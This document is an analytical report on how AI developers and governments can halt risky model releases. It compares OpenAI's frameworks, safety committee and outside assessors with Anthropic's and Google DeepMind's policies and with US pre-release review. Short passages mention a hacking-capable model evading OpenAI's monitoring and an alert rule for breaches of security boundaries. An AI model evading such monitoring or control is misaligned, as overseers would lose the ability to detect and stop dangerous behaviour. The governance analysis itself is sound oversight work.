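OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. ailabwatch pointed out the gap at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

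The gap remained when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. On August 18, the company said it was rewriting the framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra in September.

OpenAI therefore decided what "adequate" meant for a Critical model while its first such model was waiting for approval. The new rules were stricter than the old ones, and detailed safeguards would have been hard to write in 2025 for abilities that no model had yet shown. But a company that sets a standard while a model awaits approval could also make it lenient. OpenAI could prevent this by adopting the medicine company's ban on loosening a standard once a test has begun. The ban would not require OpenAI to predict what its next model will do.

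The framework already allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

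A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer document covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, and says that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days of making the changes. Its own rules could therefore allow OpenAI to change the standard, release a model under the new one and publish its reasons afterwards.

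California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework. OpenAI takes in that much about every 20 minutes, based on its revenue this summer. It would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

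Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. According to press reports, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. Constantin objects that no single team now looks at all the subjects together.

OpenAI's own framework gives some support to that objection. It warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might evade OpenAI's monitoring and so weaken the company's protection against every other risk. Specialists in separate teams could each find such a model acceptable in their own area. But specialists who work closely with product teams may find it easier to get their concerns heard, and Jain may be able to combine their findings.

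Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, among several departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The holder of that post is one of the officers who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. A gate that depends on a few officers is weaker when new people take over those posts shortly before a major release, though neither the departures nor the reorganisation proves that OpenAI's reviews have got worse.

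### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power than the Preparedness Framework suggests. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a condition of restructuring. The agreement kept the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the company and made the committee part of the Foundation. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

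This power is strong on paper because the committee doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment of the agreement's first year. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on both boards. If the full board voted on whether to halt a model, those two would need support from at least four of the other nine, who also have duties to the company's investors.

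The campaigners call this a structural conflict of interest. They also point to directors' outside investments. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, another director, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. A long pause could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, so such investments may affect decisions at a safety gate even though they are unrelated to the model under review.

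The instruction to ignore shareholders' returns may help with directors' self-interest, but it does much less to counter their beliefs about the model. After months of hearing how good it is, they can sincerely conclude that releasing it serves the mission.

There is no clear public record of the committee using its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has not publicly credited the committee with the August 2026 pause. The committee may never have needed to act, may have secured changes privately, or may have been too deferential. Publishing a yearly count of the releases it reviewed, changed and delayed would help outsiders judge which explanation is right without revealing secrets.

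The committee's effect also depends on how many releases it reviews. Suppose the chief executive stops half of all dangerous releases. If the committee examines one in five of the rest and stops half of those, the company stops 55% in total. If the committee had to approve every release and still stopped half of the dangerous ones it examined, the company would stop 75%. These figures assume that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same staff reports. The campaigners also cite doubts that a coalition called Not For Private Gain raised in 2025 about how much a handful of part-time directors can do.

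### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. Under the new version, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

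Besides pointing to less careful rivals, Anthropic said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that it might be impossible to show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

People can easily dispute a threshold that nobody can measure, and those with the most to lose from a pause are likely to argue hardest. But the new promise does not apply when a rival is ahead, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can stop without having promised to.

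Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. Control over the standard is therefore further from the product team than at OpenAI, although this did not prevent the February revision. Decisions about individual models are still made inside the company.

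Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. Periodic tests are meant to show when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. Some large-scale uses inside the company require a similar review.

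Early warnings are an advantage because they can come before a launch date. But the framework doesn't make clear which individuals would refuse a release, or what would happen if they disagreed with Google's senior management. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments. The dispute was about disclosure and doesn't show that anyone at Google wanted to hold the model back.

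### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company announced the first phase on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study, among other things, how well models behave and how well the company's monitoring works.

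Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the programme falls well short of what OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

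OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but a worried employee is unlikely to speak freely if the company has to be told first. A company does have good reason to limit who can see unreleased models, and an approved list tells employees which conversations are allowed, which was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

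The programme could help when warnings get lost, because assessors can notice a problem that a manager's summary leaves out. It would help less when executives hear a warning and ignore it, and NPR's account does not mention any power to delay a release. Assessors can publish their findings, and NPR notes that a recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. This pressure depends on how much the company lets assessors publish and how soon, since findings that appear after a launch can affect only later decisions.

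### The US government's early look

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but in practice the government has gone further. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare concluded that the result works like a licensing system.

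The withdrawal is the clearest public example of an outsider stopping a developer, and it did not depend on the voluntary framework. Officials had not announced Anthropic's models or promised them to customers, so they had no earlier commitment to releasing them. They may have other interests, including military uses of AI and competition with China.

Thirty days is also late, because by then the developer has trained the model and probably chosen a launch date. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. A secret standard is hard for a product team to rewrite, but outsiders cannot tell what counts as passing or whether officials are applying it consistently.

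### How the arrangements compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most systematic comparison of developers' own rules, though it dates from 2025, before Anthropic's revision. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, so most could improve greatly by copying each other.

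SaferAI scored the risk frameworks of twelve AI companies against a standard it had helped to develop. Most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document.

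Set against the four tests, the arrangements in late 2026 have different weaknesses.

| Who can act | Early enough? | Standard out of the team's reach? | No stake? | Affordable stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Sometimes, if forecasts raise concern | No | No | Partly, through a restricted release |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Unclear | Partly, as it can halt a model that passes | Partly, given the shared directors | No known provision |
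| Anthropic's leadership | Sometimes | Partly, as the board approves changes | No | Hardest when a rival is ahead |
| Google DeepMind's governance body | Often, if early warnings work | No | Unclear | No known provision |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Possibly | They can judge but not set it | Mostly | They have no known power to stop |
| US government | Late | Yes, but it is secret | No product to defend | The developer bears the cost |

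The last column is the weakest, because companies have written a lot about who decides and very little about how they would sustain a long delay. A restricted release helps by letting OpenAI offer a model to vetted customers while it works on the safeguards. But the company could start to treat a restricted release as the strictest option, even for a model that nobody should have yet.

One of OpenAI's newer rules makes it easier to stop work promptly, though it applies to single pieces of work and not to releases. In its August statement on slowing development, OpenAI said that its monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems likely to have broken through an important security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Uncertainty therefore leads to a stop, and a mistaken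 stop may delay the work by only a few hours. The rule is not a complete answer, because the research team has an interest in carrying on and OpenAI can change the rule.

The medicine company could use a similar procedure from the first week of testing. Whenever a tester reported a dangerous answer, the team would have one working day to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, launch preparations would stop until they had fixed the fault. Stopping in April would do the company very little harm, and the executives would get used to it before they had a November launch date to defend.
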